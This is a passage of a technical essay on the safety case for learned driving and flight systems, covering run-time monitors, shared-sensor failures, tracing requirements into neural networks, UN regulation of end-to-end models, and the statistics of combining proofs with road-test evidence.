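Run-time assurance works only if the fallback is safe. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing, and an aeroplane in flight cannot halt. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which the system terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over populated land. Losing the drone is acceptable because it carries only cargo over empty land. An air taxi with passengers would need a different fallback.

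In traffic, a fallback that is safe one second can be unsafe the next. Hard braking is dangerous with a lorry close behind, and oncoming traffic can rule out swerving. Online verification handles this better than a fixed fallback because the car looks for an emergency manoeuvre before adopting each plan. But another driver can still break the traffic rules and block that manoeuvre after the check. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how often this happens and how severe the resulting crashes would be.

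Before relying on a monitor, the developer should also ask whether it is easier to verify than the planner. Cofer raises this doubt about monitors and backups in general. A monitor for taxiing needs little more than a sideways distance. A monitor for city driving needs the position and possible movements of everyone nearby, which takes most of the car's perception system. Guan and colleagues still list run-time safety assurance among the open challenges for end-to-end driving.

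### Switching back and forth

Each intervention can create new risks, particularly if the vehicle keeps switching between the planner and the fallback. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes take hold after 0.1 seconds instead of the permitted 0.3. After about 0.7 seconds of braking, the robot has slowed to 6.7 m/s, and its distance from the boundary is again sufficient for its speed. If the monitor returns control at once and the planner accelerates, the monitor soon has to intervene again. A car that did this would brake hard repeatedly as it approached the obstacle, and the driver behind might not expect it to brake a second time.

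F3269-21 recommends that designers prevent frequent switching and specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. Designers often reduce switching by returning control to the planner only after the vehicle has gained some extra distance or a set time has passed. But this keeps the vehicle in its fallback for longer, which matters if the fallback is to stop in traffic. It also makes the rate of interventions part of the safety evidence. The proof still holds when the developer installs a new planner, but the developer has to measure the intervention rate again.

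### When the monitor and planner share bad data

A monitor can run on a separate computer, with different software from a different team, and still fail together with the planner if both use the same sensor. In the 13.5-metre example, the 2-metre error affects both, so the planner does not slow down and the monitor does not intervene. The input manager's range check would not catch the error, because 13.5 metres is a plausible reading.

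Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot. This independence protects against software faults in the autopilot, but the safety case also has to show where each part gets its data. The taxiing demonstration used several sensors, but the edge-detection monitor and the neural network both depend on camera images, so glare could affect both. The monitors also correct one another, so a wrong camera estimate could spread to all three. The camera's estimate can reset the GPS position, and the acceleration-based monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two.

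A developer can look for these connections by tracing every input of the monitor and the fallback to its sensor, power supply and software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a neural-network autopilot for formation flying and includes common-cause scenarios of this sort. The planned test aircraft also have a safety pilot on board and independent limits on how they may fly.

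The developer also cannot multiply the failure rates of a planner and a monitor that share a sensor. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 encounters and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000, multiplying gives one missed mistake in a million encounters. But if the same sensor fault causes all these failures, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. To claim a lower rate, the developer must measure how often the monitor fails in the encounters where the planner is wrong.

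## Where learned components break the safety argument

An engineer can follow the wiring to find a sensor that the planner and its monitor share. Tracing a safety requirement through the software is harder, because the engineer can follow it only as far as the first neural network.

In a conventional safety case, engineers start from a hazard and write a requirement for the whole vehicle to prevent it. They divide that requirement among the components, design each component to meet its share, write the code and test it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the baseline for any safety process. The requirements at each level must preserve the intent of the level above, and an assessor must be able to trace them back to it.

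A car is travelling at 50 km/h. Its brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it at 6 m/s², so it covers 6.9 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, a total of 23.0 metres. The table traces one hazard down to a hand-written braking rule and the learned detector that supplies the rule with distances.

| Link | Hand-written braking rule | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
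| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian | The same |
| System requirement | The car stops before any pedestrian in its path | The same |
| Component requirement | Brake fully when the reported distance falls to 23.5 metres | Place the pedestrian no more than 0.5 metres from the true position |
| Design | The stopping-distance formula | A type of network and a set of labelled pictures |
| Code | A few lines that compare two numbers | Millions of weights |
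| Test | Distances just above and below 23.5 metres | Labelled pictures held back from training |

The detector's requirement is as clear as the rule's. The trouble starts at the design, where there is no formula to check against it.

### Requirements end at the network's output

Engineers can further refine the detector's requirement into a limit on pixel error. Suppose its camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian $d$ metres away then appear $1400/d$ pixels below the horizon, which is 60.9 pixels at 23 metres and 59.6 at 23.5. To keep the distance error under half a metre at that range, the network must locate the feet to within 1.3 pixels.

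A tester can check a limit of 1.3 pixels, but nobody can divide it into requirements for individual weights, because nearly all the weights affect the position the detector reports for every pedestrian. An assessor can trace a requirement for the braking rule to a few lines of code, but every requirement for the detector traces to the same file of weights.

The safety argument breaks in the same way when engineers update a learned component. Correcting the braking rule for pedestrians leaves a separate rule for cyclists unchanged, so the test results for the cyclist rule still hold. But retraining the detector on more pictures of pedestrians can change all its weights, and the earlier results for cyclists no longer count.

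The usual solution is to stop tracing at the network's boundary and collect evidence about the network as a whole. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), distinguishes the trained model from the component around it, which also includes the ordinary code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. In the example, the limit of 1.3 pixels applies to the model and the limit of half a metre to the component, since ordinary code converts one into the other. The report's appendix shows how to write requirements for the system, the component and the model with FRET, a NASA tool that gives restricted English sentences an exact mathematical meaning. An assessor can then check each translation down to the model's output. For a small network, a proof can show that this output meets its requirement,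 as with the ACAS Xu properties.

### Training data in place of a specification

A pedestrian detector learns from labelled pictures rather than a written definition of a pedestrian, so whatever the labels include or leave out becomes the definition. Recorded drives have the same role for a planner that learns by imitation. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a planner that also rolls through them has correctly learned the task it was trained on.

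A test can miss faults that a network learns from its training data, because the test data often comes from the same source. If the labelling instructions leave out people sitting on the kerb, the network learns to ignore them, and a test set labelled under those instructions counts each omission as correct. The assessor should read the labelling instructions alongside the list of hazards. It also helps to choose one hazard, such as a child half hidden by a parked car at dusk, and ask to see the pictures of it in the data.

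The proposed repair is to write requirements for the data. Agogino and colleagues want evidence that the data is at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. These aims can conflict. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A representative test set of 5,000 pedestrians then contains about five wheelchair users, and a detector that misses all five can still score 99.9%. To measure how well the detector finds wheelchair users, the developer has to collect far more pictures of them than a representative sample would contain, and report those results separately.

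Independent labelling of a sample would reveal some of the remaining gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has asked a UN working group on AI in vehicles to include a lack of independence between development and verification in its catalogue of risks.

### A pedestrian two metres out of place

Suppose a planner has a correct, machine-checked proof that the car never hits a pedestrian, provided that the detector places every pedestrian within half a metre of their true position. If the detector is wrong by two metres, the proof no longer guarantees that the car will avoid the pedestrian.

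An error along the road has the same effect as the delivery robot's faulty distance reading. The planner brakes at a reported 23.5 metres, but the pedestrian standing in the car's path is only 21.5 metres away, so the car hits them at about 15 km/h. The budget Krook and colleagues derived, one encounter in a hundred, applies only to impacts below 10 km/h, so it does not cover this collision.

A sideways error of the same size is much worse. Now the pedestrian is on the pavement, walking towards the road at 1.8 m/s, the highest speed the proof allows for. When the car is 23 metres away, it can only just stop in time. It will reach the pedestrian's line of travel in 1.66 seconds, and the pedestrian can walk 3.0 metres in that time. With the half-metre allowance for error, the planner may therefore keep going if the pedestrian appears to be more than 3.5 metres from the car's path. The pedestrian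 is actually 2 metres from the path, but the detector reports 4 metres.

If the error persists, the reported position never causes the planner to brake, because it still puts the pedestrian a metre clear of the path when the car arrives. By then the pedestrian is actually a metre inside the path, and the car hits them at 50 km/h.

The proof is correct in both cases because it concerns the scene that the detector reports. An assessor can find this gap by marking each variable in the theorem that comes from a learned component. Those variables need evidence about the real scene from a better source than the car's own sensors, such as a surveyed test track.

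A larger margin only partly solves the problem. To allow for 2 metres of sideways error, the planner would have to brake for anyone within 5 metres of its path, which would include most people on an ordinary pavement. The safety case instead needs to show that large errors last long enough to matter in only a small share of encounters. Developers can't work out that share from the error rate per picture alone. Suppose the detector processes ten pictures a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, it would almost never miss the same person for a whole second. But successive pictures show the same coat against the same background, so one miss makes the next more likely.

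A limit on position error doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses or whose movement the software predicts wrongly. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. US investigators found that the software repeatedly reclassified her and never predicted her path correctly. A proof about that car's planner would have needed separate assumptions about detection, position and predicted movement.

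### When conditions differ from the training data

A test result estimates how often the detector fails in conditions like those of the test. That estimate may no longer apply under distribution shift, when the conditions in use differ from those in the training and test data.

Some shifts change only how often familiar conditions occur. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions but 5% when a low sun shines on a wet road. If those conditions make up 1% of the test data, the overall miss rate is about 0.15%. In a northern city in November, where they might make up 20%, the rate rises to about 1.1%, although the network hasn't changed. The developer can recalculate the rate for the new city only if the test results are broken down by condition.

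Other shifts introduce things that the training data doesn't contain. A person standing on an electric scooter looks much like a pedestrian but can travel at 25 km/h. If the training data is older than the scooters, no recalculation will reveal the problem. Cars don't learn to correct it on the road either, because regulated safety systems don't train in the field, according to a UN document that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

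This can happen when a car is well inside its declared operational design domain (ODD). An ODD of "urban roads up to 70 km/h" includes both the low sun and the scooter. Agogino and colleagues apply the idea of an ODD to the learned component itself, describing the inputs engineers design it to handle. An assessor can compare that description with the vehicle's ODD and with where and when the developer collected the data. A test in a city that contributed no training data is a good check because it shows how much performance falls in new surroundings.

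SACE asks the developer to show that the vehicle recognises when it is leaving or re-entering its intended operating conditions, makes either transition safely, and minimises risk while outside them. Recognition is the hardest of these for a learned component. A run-time monitor can compare camera images with the training data, as one did in the Collins taxiing demonstration. But a detector can make serious errors on images that look familiar and none on images that don't, so the developer has to measure how many of the detector's dangerous errors the monitor catches.

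### How SACE and AMLAS rebuild the chain

The University of York first issued SACE in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026. Most of the revision concerns verification, so developers whose safety cases follow the 2022 version should compare their verification arguments with the new pattern.

The top claim in SACE is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One branch of the argument covers operation inside the defined context, and another covers operation outside it. For the first branch, the developer writes a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the system must behave to deal with every identified hazardous scenario, and then argues that the design satisfies it.

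The argument has the same structure at each level of the design. For every safety requirement, the developer must provide evidence that the design meets it, pass it down to the next level, or do both. The developer must also justify the requirements and the design at that level, and show that hazardous failures are under control.

In the pedestrian example, the requirement to stop in time passes down to the planner and the detector. The proof is evidence for the planner, so that branch of the safety argument can end there. The detector has to meet the half-metre limit. SACE does not cover individual components, and for learned ones it refers developers to York's companion guidance, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems).

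AMLAS has six stages. The developer defines the component's role and the safety requirements allocated to it, then turns these into requirements for the model, such as the 1.3 pixels. The developer then collects the data, trains the model, and verifies it on data kept separate from its development. In the last stage, the developer puts the model into the system and checks that it still meets its requirements there. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument that uses it.

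AMLAS thus replaces the missing trace into the weights with an argument about how the developer produced them and how the finished model behaves. This argument is weaker than a trace, because a careful process can still produce a detector that misses people on the kerb, and the tests may not reveal it. But an assessor can see which step the claim depends on and ask for more evidence there.

SACE also marks the points in the argument where the developer must justify their confidence, for example that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. Hawkins and colleagues provide many patterns for these confidence arguments because so much about an autonomous system is uncertain. A developer could similarly mark the half-metre limit or the unsupported limit on pedestrians' speed in the safety case by Krook and colleagues.

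The guidance has limits that matter for a safety case. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, considers one system at a time, covers only work done before deployment, and needs a design with identifiable components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier safety cases that rely on methods of this family. They concern such components, including the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo driving software and SMIRK, a learned emergency-braking system for pedestrians.

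### NASA's list of evidence for aircraft

Agogino and colleagues wrote their report to help the FAA and industry develop rules for learned components. The report groups the evidence by stage of development. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each group with the example of a network that finds the runway centreline in camera images.

| What the evidence concerns | Illustration |
|---|---|
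| Requirements for the function, its safety limits and its operating environment | Sideways error below 0.5 metres, by day, on dry runways |
| The model's performance, complexity and design, and the choice of algorithm | Reasons for using a network of this size |
| Performance during development, after training, and after conversion to executable form | Errors on the same images at all three points |
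| Details of the implementation needed for that conversion | Number format and software library on the aircraft's computer |
| Integration into the component and then the aircraft | Tests with the real camera and steering |
| Verification and validation of everything above | Coverage of runways and lighting by the test images, formal analysis |

The third row addresses the problem Jia and Rinard demonstrated, where the running network behaves differently from the one engineers verified. Formal methods appear in the last row, where they can help specify, analyse and check properties. A proof is therefore one of many items, and it supports the others only if the requirements in the first row are right.

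Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, and they describe their list as incomplete. An applicant can use it to find missing topics but not to argue that the evidence is sufficient. Their report focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. A planner that imitates recorded drivers may fit that description, but one trained by reinforcement learning does not.

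### End-to-end models

The two-metre example relied on an explicit estimate of the pedestrian's position, which a fully end-to-end model does not produce. Such a model may go wrong for the same reason as the detector, but it has no position estimate to compare with the pedestrian's true position.

The assessor can detect this break by checking where each variable in the theorem exists in the running software. Some end-to-end models output a list of objects alongside their driving commands, but the commands may not depend on the list. Training rewards the model for getting both right without forcing them to agree, so it could list a pedestrian 21 metres ahead and still accelerate.

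One fix is to apply the property to the path the model proposes and get the positions of objects from another source. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (Nikkei Business, 2026), a report on an industry summit in Japan, describes such a design from the chip maker NVIDIA. A conventional driving system and an AI model that reasons about the scene each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and chooses one. A proof about stopping distances could apply to the arbitration layer, but that layer, like any monitor for city driving, would still depend on perception.

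NVIDIA's largest model of this type has 34 billion parameters, and the version for cars has about 2 billion. Engineers make the smaller model by training it to imitate the larger one and then storing its weights at lower precision. Test results for the larger model are therefore poor evidence about the smaller one, and the developer has to repeat the tests on it.

### Safety case patterns for SimLingo

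NVIDIA's model is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into driving actions, often with an explanation in words. Some of these models also accept instructions from passengers, which creates a hazard older driving systems did not have. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

Yu and colleagues built a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They started with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use, listing what the system should do, how each function could fail, and what would happen as a result in nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is harmless.

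This led to two reusable argument patterns. The first supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the second that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim. Yu and colleagues justify the second partly by the penalty points that SimLingo would collect in the simulator if it rejected suitable instructions. A better reason on a real road is that refusing to pull over for an ill passenger can itself be dangerous.

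The patterns re-establish the link from hazard to behaviour without examining the model's internals. That is reasonable when no internal component can be cited as evidence, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the list of situations. All nine situations describe what the car is doing, while the danger of reversing depends on what is behind it. A developer would have to divide "vehicle reversing" into cases narrow enough to test. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, also applies only in its stated context, a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Reusing the argument for a real car would require new evidence for every claim.

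Nobody could prove that a model rejects every dangerous instruction, because there is no complete list of the ways to phrase one. A more promising property is that the car never reverses into an occupied space, whatever the passenger has asked for. A run-time monitor could enforce that without interpreting the instruction, as long as it had accurate data on which spaces were occupied.

### Japan's proposal and the case for separate rules

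On 2 October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group responsible for R185 and GTR 26 look specifically at end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they rely less on detailed maps. But engineers have little insight into how the systems reach decisions, may be unable to reproduce a failure, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan suggested identifying the issues, then discussing them, including whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements, before amending the rules.

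Those who think the existing rules suffice can point out that R185 already applies to the behaviour of the whole vehicle and requires a safety case however the software works. A collision does a pedestrian the same harm whether or not the car has a separate planner. A special category for end-to-end systems would also be hard to define. Guan and colleagues found that many systems described as end-to-end keep some internal structure, so a manufacturer might escape the extra rules by adding an output that has no effect on the driving.

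The case for separate requirements is strongest after a crash. In the two-metre example, a car with separate components could record the position that the planner received, so investigators could see that the detector was at fault. Engineers could then measure whether a new detector makes such errors less often. With a fully end-to-end model, the engineers would have the images and the steering commands. They could retrain the model until it avoided the pedestrian in a replay of the crash, but one successful replay would not show that they had removed the cause. A written explanation from the model would not establish the cause either, unless the developer could show that it reflects what determined the steering.

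This difference is smaller than it first appears. Investigators can trace the crash to a learned detector but may still be unable to find out why it misplaced the pedestrian. Any manufacturer that uses machine learning for perception has part of this problem.

Governments and industry seem to lean towards the existing rules. In a later update, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, Japan reported a common view that the R185 framework generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be a special case. Respondents also agreed that it is important to explain decisions and find the causes of failures. Japan wants to explore explainability further and move on to discussing a regulatory response, which could mean amending R185 or only revising the guidance.

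Both positions would fit fairly well with a rule requiring the manufacturer of any automated car to be able to find the cause of a serious failure and show that its correction works. Manufacturers of end-to-end systems would find this harder, but the rule wouldn't need to mention them. It would also suit the mandate for the second phase of the UN work, which requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral.

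Assessors would still need to know what to look for. The proposal that led to the UN working group on AI, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group has since produced a reference document, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks. An earlier draft also said that current rules may need to be evaluated for whether they adequately cover testing and updating AI. These documents give an assessor good reasons to ask how a requirement can be traced into the network, but they do not define an acceptable answer.

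The group that will revise R185 and GTR 26 is due to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. In the meantime, a manufacturer whose car is driven by an end-to-end learned system must make its safety case under the current R185.

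## Combining proofs with test results in numbers

Engineers can't trace requirements into a neural network, so much of the evidence about a learned component has to come from tests. But fatal crashes are so rare that even a large test programme may not include one. A proof can reduce the testing a developer needs, but only for harm that the proved property covers, and only if the developer can find out what happens when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

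### What failure-free miles can show

A car that fails once per million miles on average has only a 5% chance of driving three million miles without failing. So if a car has driven three million miles without a failure, either its failure rate is below one per million miles or it has been unusually lucky.

In general, if the probability of failure in each mile is $p$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is

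$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the failure rate per mile is $p$, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is about $e^{-pn}$, which equals 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3. After $n$ failure-free miles, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $3/n$. The same rule works for hours, braking tests or encounters with pedestrians. It assumes that the trials are independent, carry the same risk and resemble the conditions of use.

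As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion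 miles at the human rate.

These figures have hardly changed. The American rate was 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. But the fleets have grown, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the mileage alone doesn't establish a fatality rate. Their figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's headline results count deaths together with serious injuries. The miles also come from many versions of the software, in five metropolitan areas.

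The same miles are strong evidence about more common events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. But most of this evidence came after the cars were carrying passengers, so it could not have supported the decision to deploy them.

Aircraft software has much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets its target would take three times as long,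 with no failures in that time.

Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement still face a long wait. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time doesn't shorten the wait enough either, because a flight-control system processes ten or more inputs per second and testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

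Extrapolation can still be useful at less extreme failure rates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted similar models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars, and recommended using the models to help plan tests.

### What a proof changes

Without a proof, a learned planner might kill someone in ordinary conditions while every sensor and brake works as specified. With a proof, any harm that the property covers requires at least one assumption to fail first. Assumptions fail far more often than people die, so the developer can measure their failure rate with much less driving. The rate of harm per mile then satisfies

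$$r_{\text{harm}} \le r_{\text{fail}} \times q + r_{\text{outside}},$$

where $r_{\text{fail}}$ is the rate at which assumptions fail, $q$ is the probability that such a failure leads to harm, and $r_{\text{outside}}$ is the rate of harm that happens while the property holds.

Suppose the target is at most one death per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300 million miles without a death. The developer could instead show that the proof's assumptions fail at most once per 100,000 miles and that at most one failure in 1,000 causes a death. The product of these two bounds is the target rate, ignoring for now any harm that the proven property doesn't cover. Showing the first bound would take 300,000 miles without an assumption failure, and showing the second would take 3,000 assumption failures without a death.

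But at one failure per 100,000 miles, observing 3,000 failures on the road would take 300 million miles, the same distance as before. The proof reduces the driving needed only if engineers can cause the failures deliberately, on a test track or in a simulator, and the results are credible.

The developer can choose how to divide the work.

| Assumption failures, at most | Miles without one | Deaths per failure, at most | Harmless staged failures |
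|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 1 in 10 | 30 |

RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover 3 million miles in about seven weeks. A developer with a fleet that size should usually prefer more driving and fewer staged failures, if its assumptions hold that often, because 300 track tests are much easier to run well than 3,000.

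### Staging failures credibly

Suppose the proof assumes that the detector places pedestrians within half a metre of their true position. Engineers can break this assumption on a test track by adding a larger error to the detector's output while the car approaches a dummy. They then record whether the car hits the dummy and at what speed.

It is difficult to choose which errors to stage. Suppose that 99 in 100 real failures are brief and harmless, and the remaining one is a lasting two-metre error that leads to a death half the time. The probability of death per failure is then one in 200, five times the allowed limit. If the engineers stage only brief errors, all 3,000 tests may go well and the calculated bound will still be wrong.

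A developer with 300,000 failure-free miles has no real failures to copy, so it may be better to drive further and record some. If the developer sees ten failures in 1.7 million miles, it can still claim with 95% confidence that failures occur at most once per 100,000 miles, and it has ten examples. Ten are too few to reveal every type of failure, so engineers would also need to stage the rare ones that their hazard analysis predicts.

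To count how often the proof's assumptions fail on the road, the developer needs a measurement independent of the component being checked, since a detector's own output can't reveal its position errors. The count has to cover every assumption in the proof, including those about other drivers. One dirty lens can produce thousands of errors in an afternoon, and treating these as separate failures would misrepresent how often lenses get dirty.

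Some reviewers will not accept staged results as evidence for a bound as low as one in 1,000. They might accept one in ten for failures that the car usually has time to correct. The developer can then use the last row of the table and drive 30 million miles. If reviewers treat every failure as fatal, the requirement returns to 300 million miles.

### Adding the doubts and the remaining harm

Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, even if the errors are related, so the combined bound has at least 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the developer can establish each bound at 97.5% confidence, which replaces 3 with 3.7 in the rule and raises the requirements to about 370,000 miles and 3,700 staged failures.

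Harm that the proven property doesn't cover has a much larger effect. Suppose the developer allots half the target death rate to it. Showing by driving alone that such deaths occur at most once per 200 million miles would take 600 million miles without one. That is twice the distance required without a proof, so the proof reduces total testing only if the developer can also break the remaining harm down into more common events.

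A proved following distance covers rear-end crashes in which the car runs into the vehicle ahead, but not those in which another vehicle hits it from behind. Waymo recorded 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, counting both kinds together, which was nearly half of all its injury crashes. The rate was 48% lower than for human drivers, compared with 96% lower for crashes at junctions. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, 88 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 21%. A developer could combine such a rate with general accident data on how often injuries of this kind are fatal, as long as the speeds and vehicles are comparable.

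### A tested planner beside a "possibly perfect" monitor

A developer can't normally multiply the failure rates of a planner and its monitor, even if they share no sensors, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose one situation in 100 is difficult, and each system independently fails in a tenth of the difficult ones and never otherwise. Each then fails once in 1,000 situations. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million situations, but the true rate is one in 10,000.

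Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case where multiplication is valid. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design contains no dangerous fault.

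Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". The relevant number is the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

Difficult situations don't undermine this calculation. The backup either contains a dangerous fault or it doesn't, and this doesn't change between demands, so a failure of the main system on a particular demand gives no information about whether the backup has one. The calculation also assumes, pessimistically, that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does.

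This independence holds only if both probabilities are known. In practice they are judgements, and the same doubt can affect both. If the main system fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should also become less confident in a backup built to that requirement. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability $C$ for causes that could defeat both systems:

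$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le C + \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100}.$$

They suggest one in 100,000 for $C$, a limit that British nuclear guidance also recommends for claims about common causes. The total is then about two in 100,000. Half of that comes from common causes, and a better proof of the backup would not reduce that half.

In a vehicle with run-time assurance, the learned planner acts as the main system and the proved monitor as the backup. Testing provides evidence of the planner's failure rate, and the proof provides evidence that the monitor is perfect. Suppose the planner would break a safety limit once per 10,000 miles and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. The bound on undetected violations is then one per 10 million miles, plus the rate of those caused by anything the planner and monitor share, such as a camera.

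A system with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing them. A reviewer should therefore ask how sensitive the bound is to this probability. If the monitor's probability of imperfection were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the bound would rise to one violation per million miles.

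The result also suits some monitors better than others. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish the monitor's logic, which can be perfect, from how well the monitored property matches the real danger. That match varies between situations, so it needs a failure rate instead. For a monitor in city traffic, perception errors will probably add far more risk than logic faults.

Adding a monitor also creates a risk of false alarms. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 flagged the aircraft's rapid rolling as physically implausible and treated it as a sign of a failed data connection. It reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were recovering from a series of stalls. The monitor had worked as specified, but the rolling was real. A developer needs a separate bound on needless interventions, and this bound may have to be strict in traffic, where such interventions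 could cause rear-end crashes.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which may fail so rarely that it hardly differs from a perfect one in practice.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with what the developer knew before the test, including any proof, which the $3/n$ rule leaves out. The assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then updates them using the test results. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below the limit. People often misread 95% confidence as this probability.

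Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the safety claim.

For example, suppose an assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the car kills at most $\varepsilon$ = one person per billion miles. The claim is that it kills at most $b$ = one per 100 million. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where the car misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are at least

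$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(b-\varepsilon)n}.$$

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The table shows how many miles without a death it takes to get there.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is at most 1 per billion miles | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs more driving than the $3/n$ rule requires, while one who starts at 94% needs very little. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem in this way also observed that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The researcher still considered this approach more realistic than ignoring the earlier evidence, because nobody would put a car on the road without precautions that gave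 some reason to trust it.

A proof can contribute to the calculation by helping to justify that earlier confidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that the method is most useful when the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. However, a proof about pedestrians can't justify 90% confidence in the rate of deaths from all causes. The developer should either apply the method only to harm that the property covers or support the figure with evidence about the other hazards too. The developer must not use the same miles both to set the prior and to update it. The developer also can't reuse the 90% from the two combined test bounds as the prior confidence, because that figure was a confidence level, not a probability that the claim is true.

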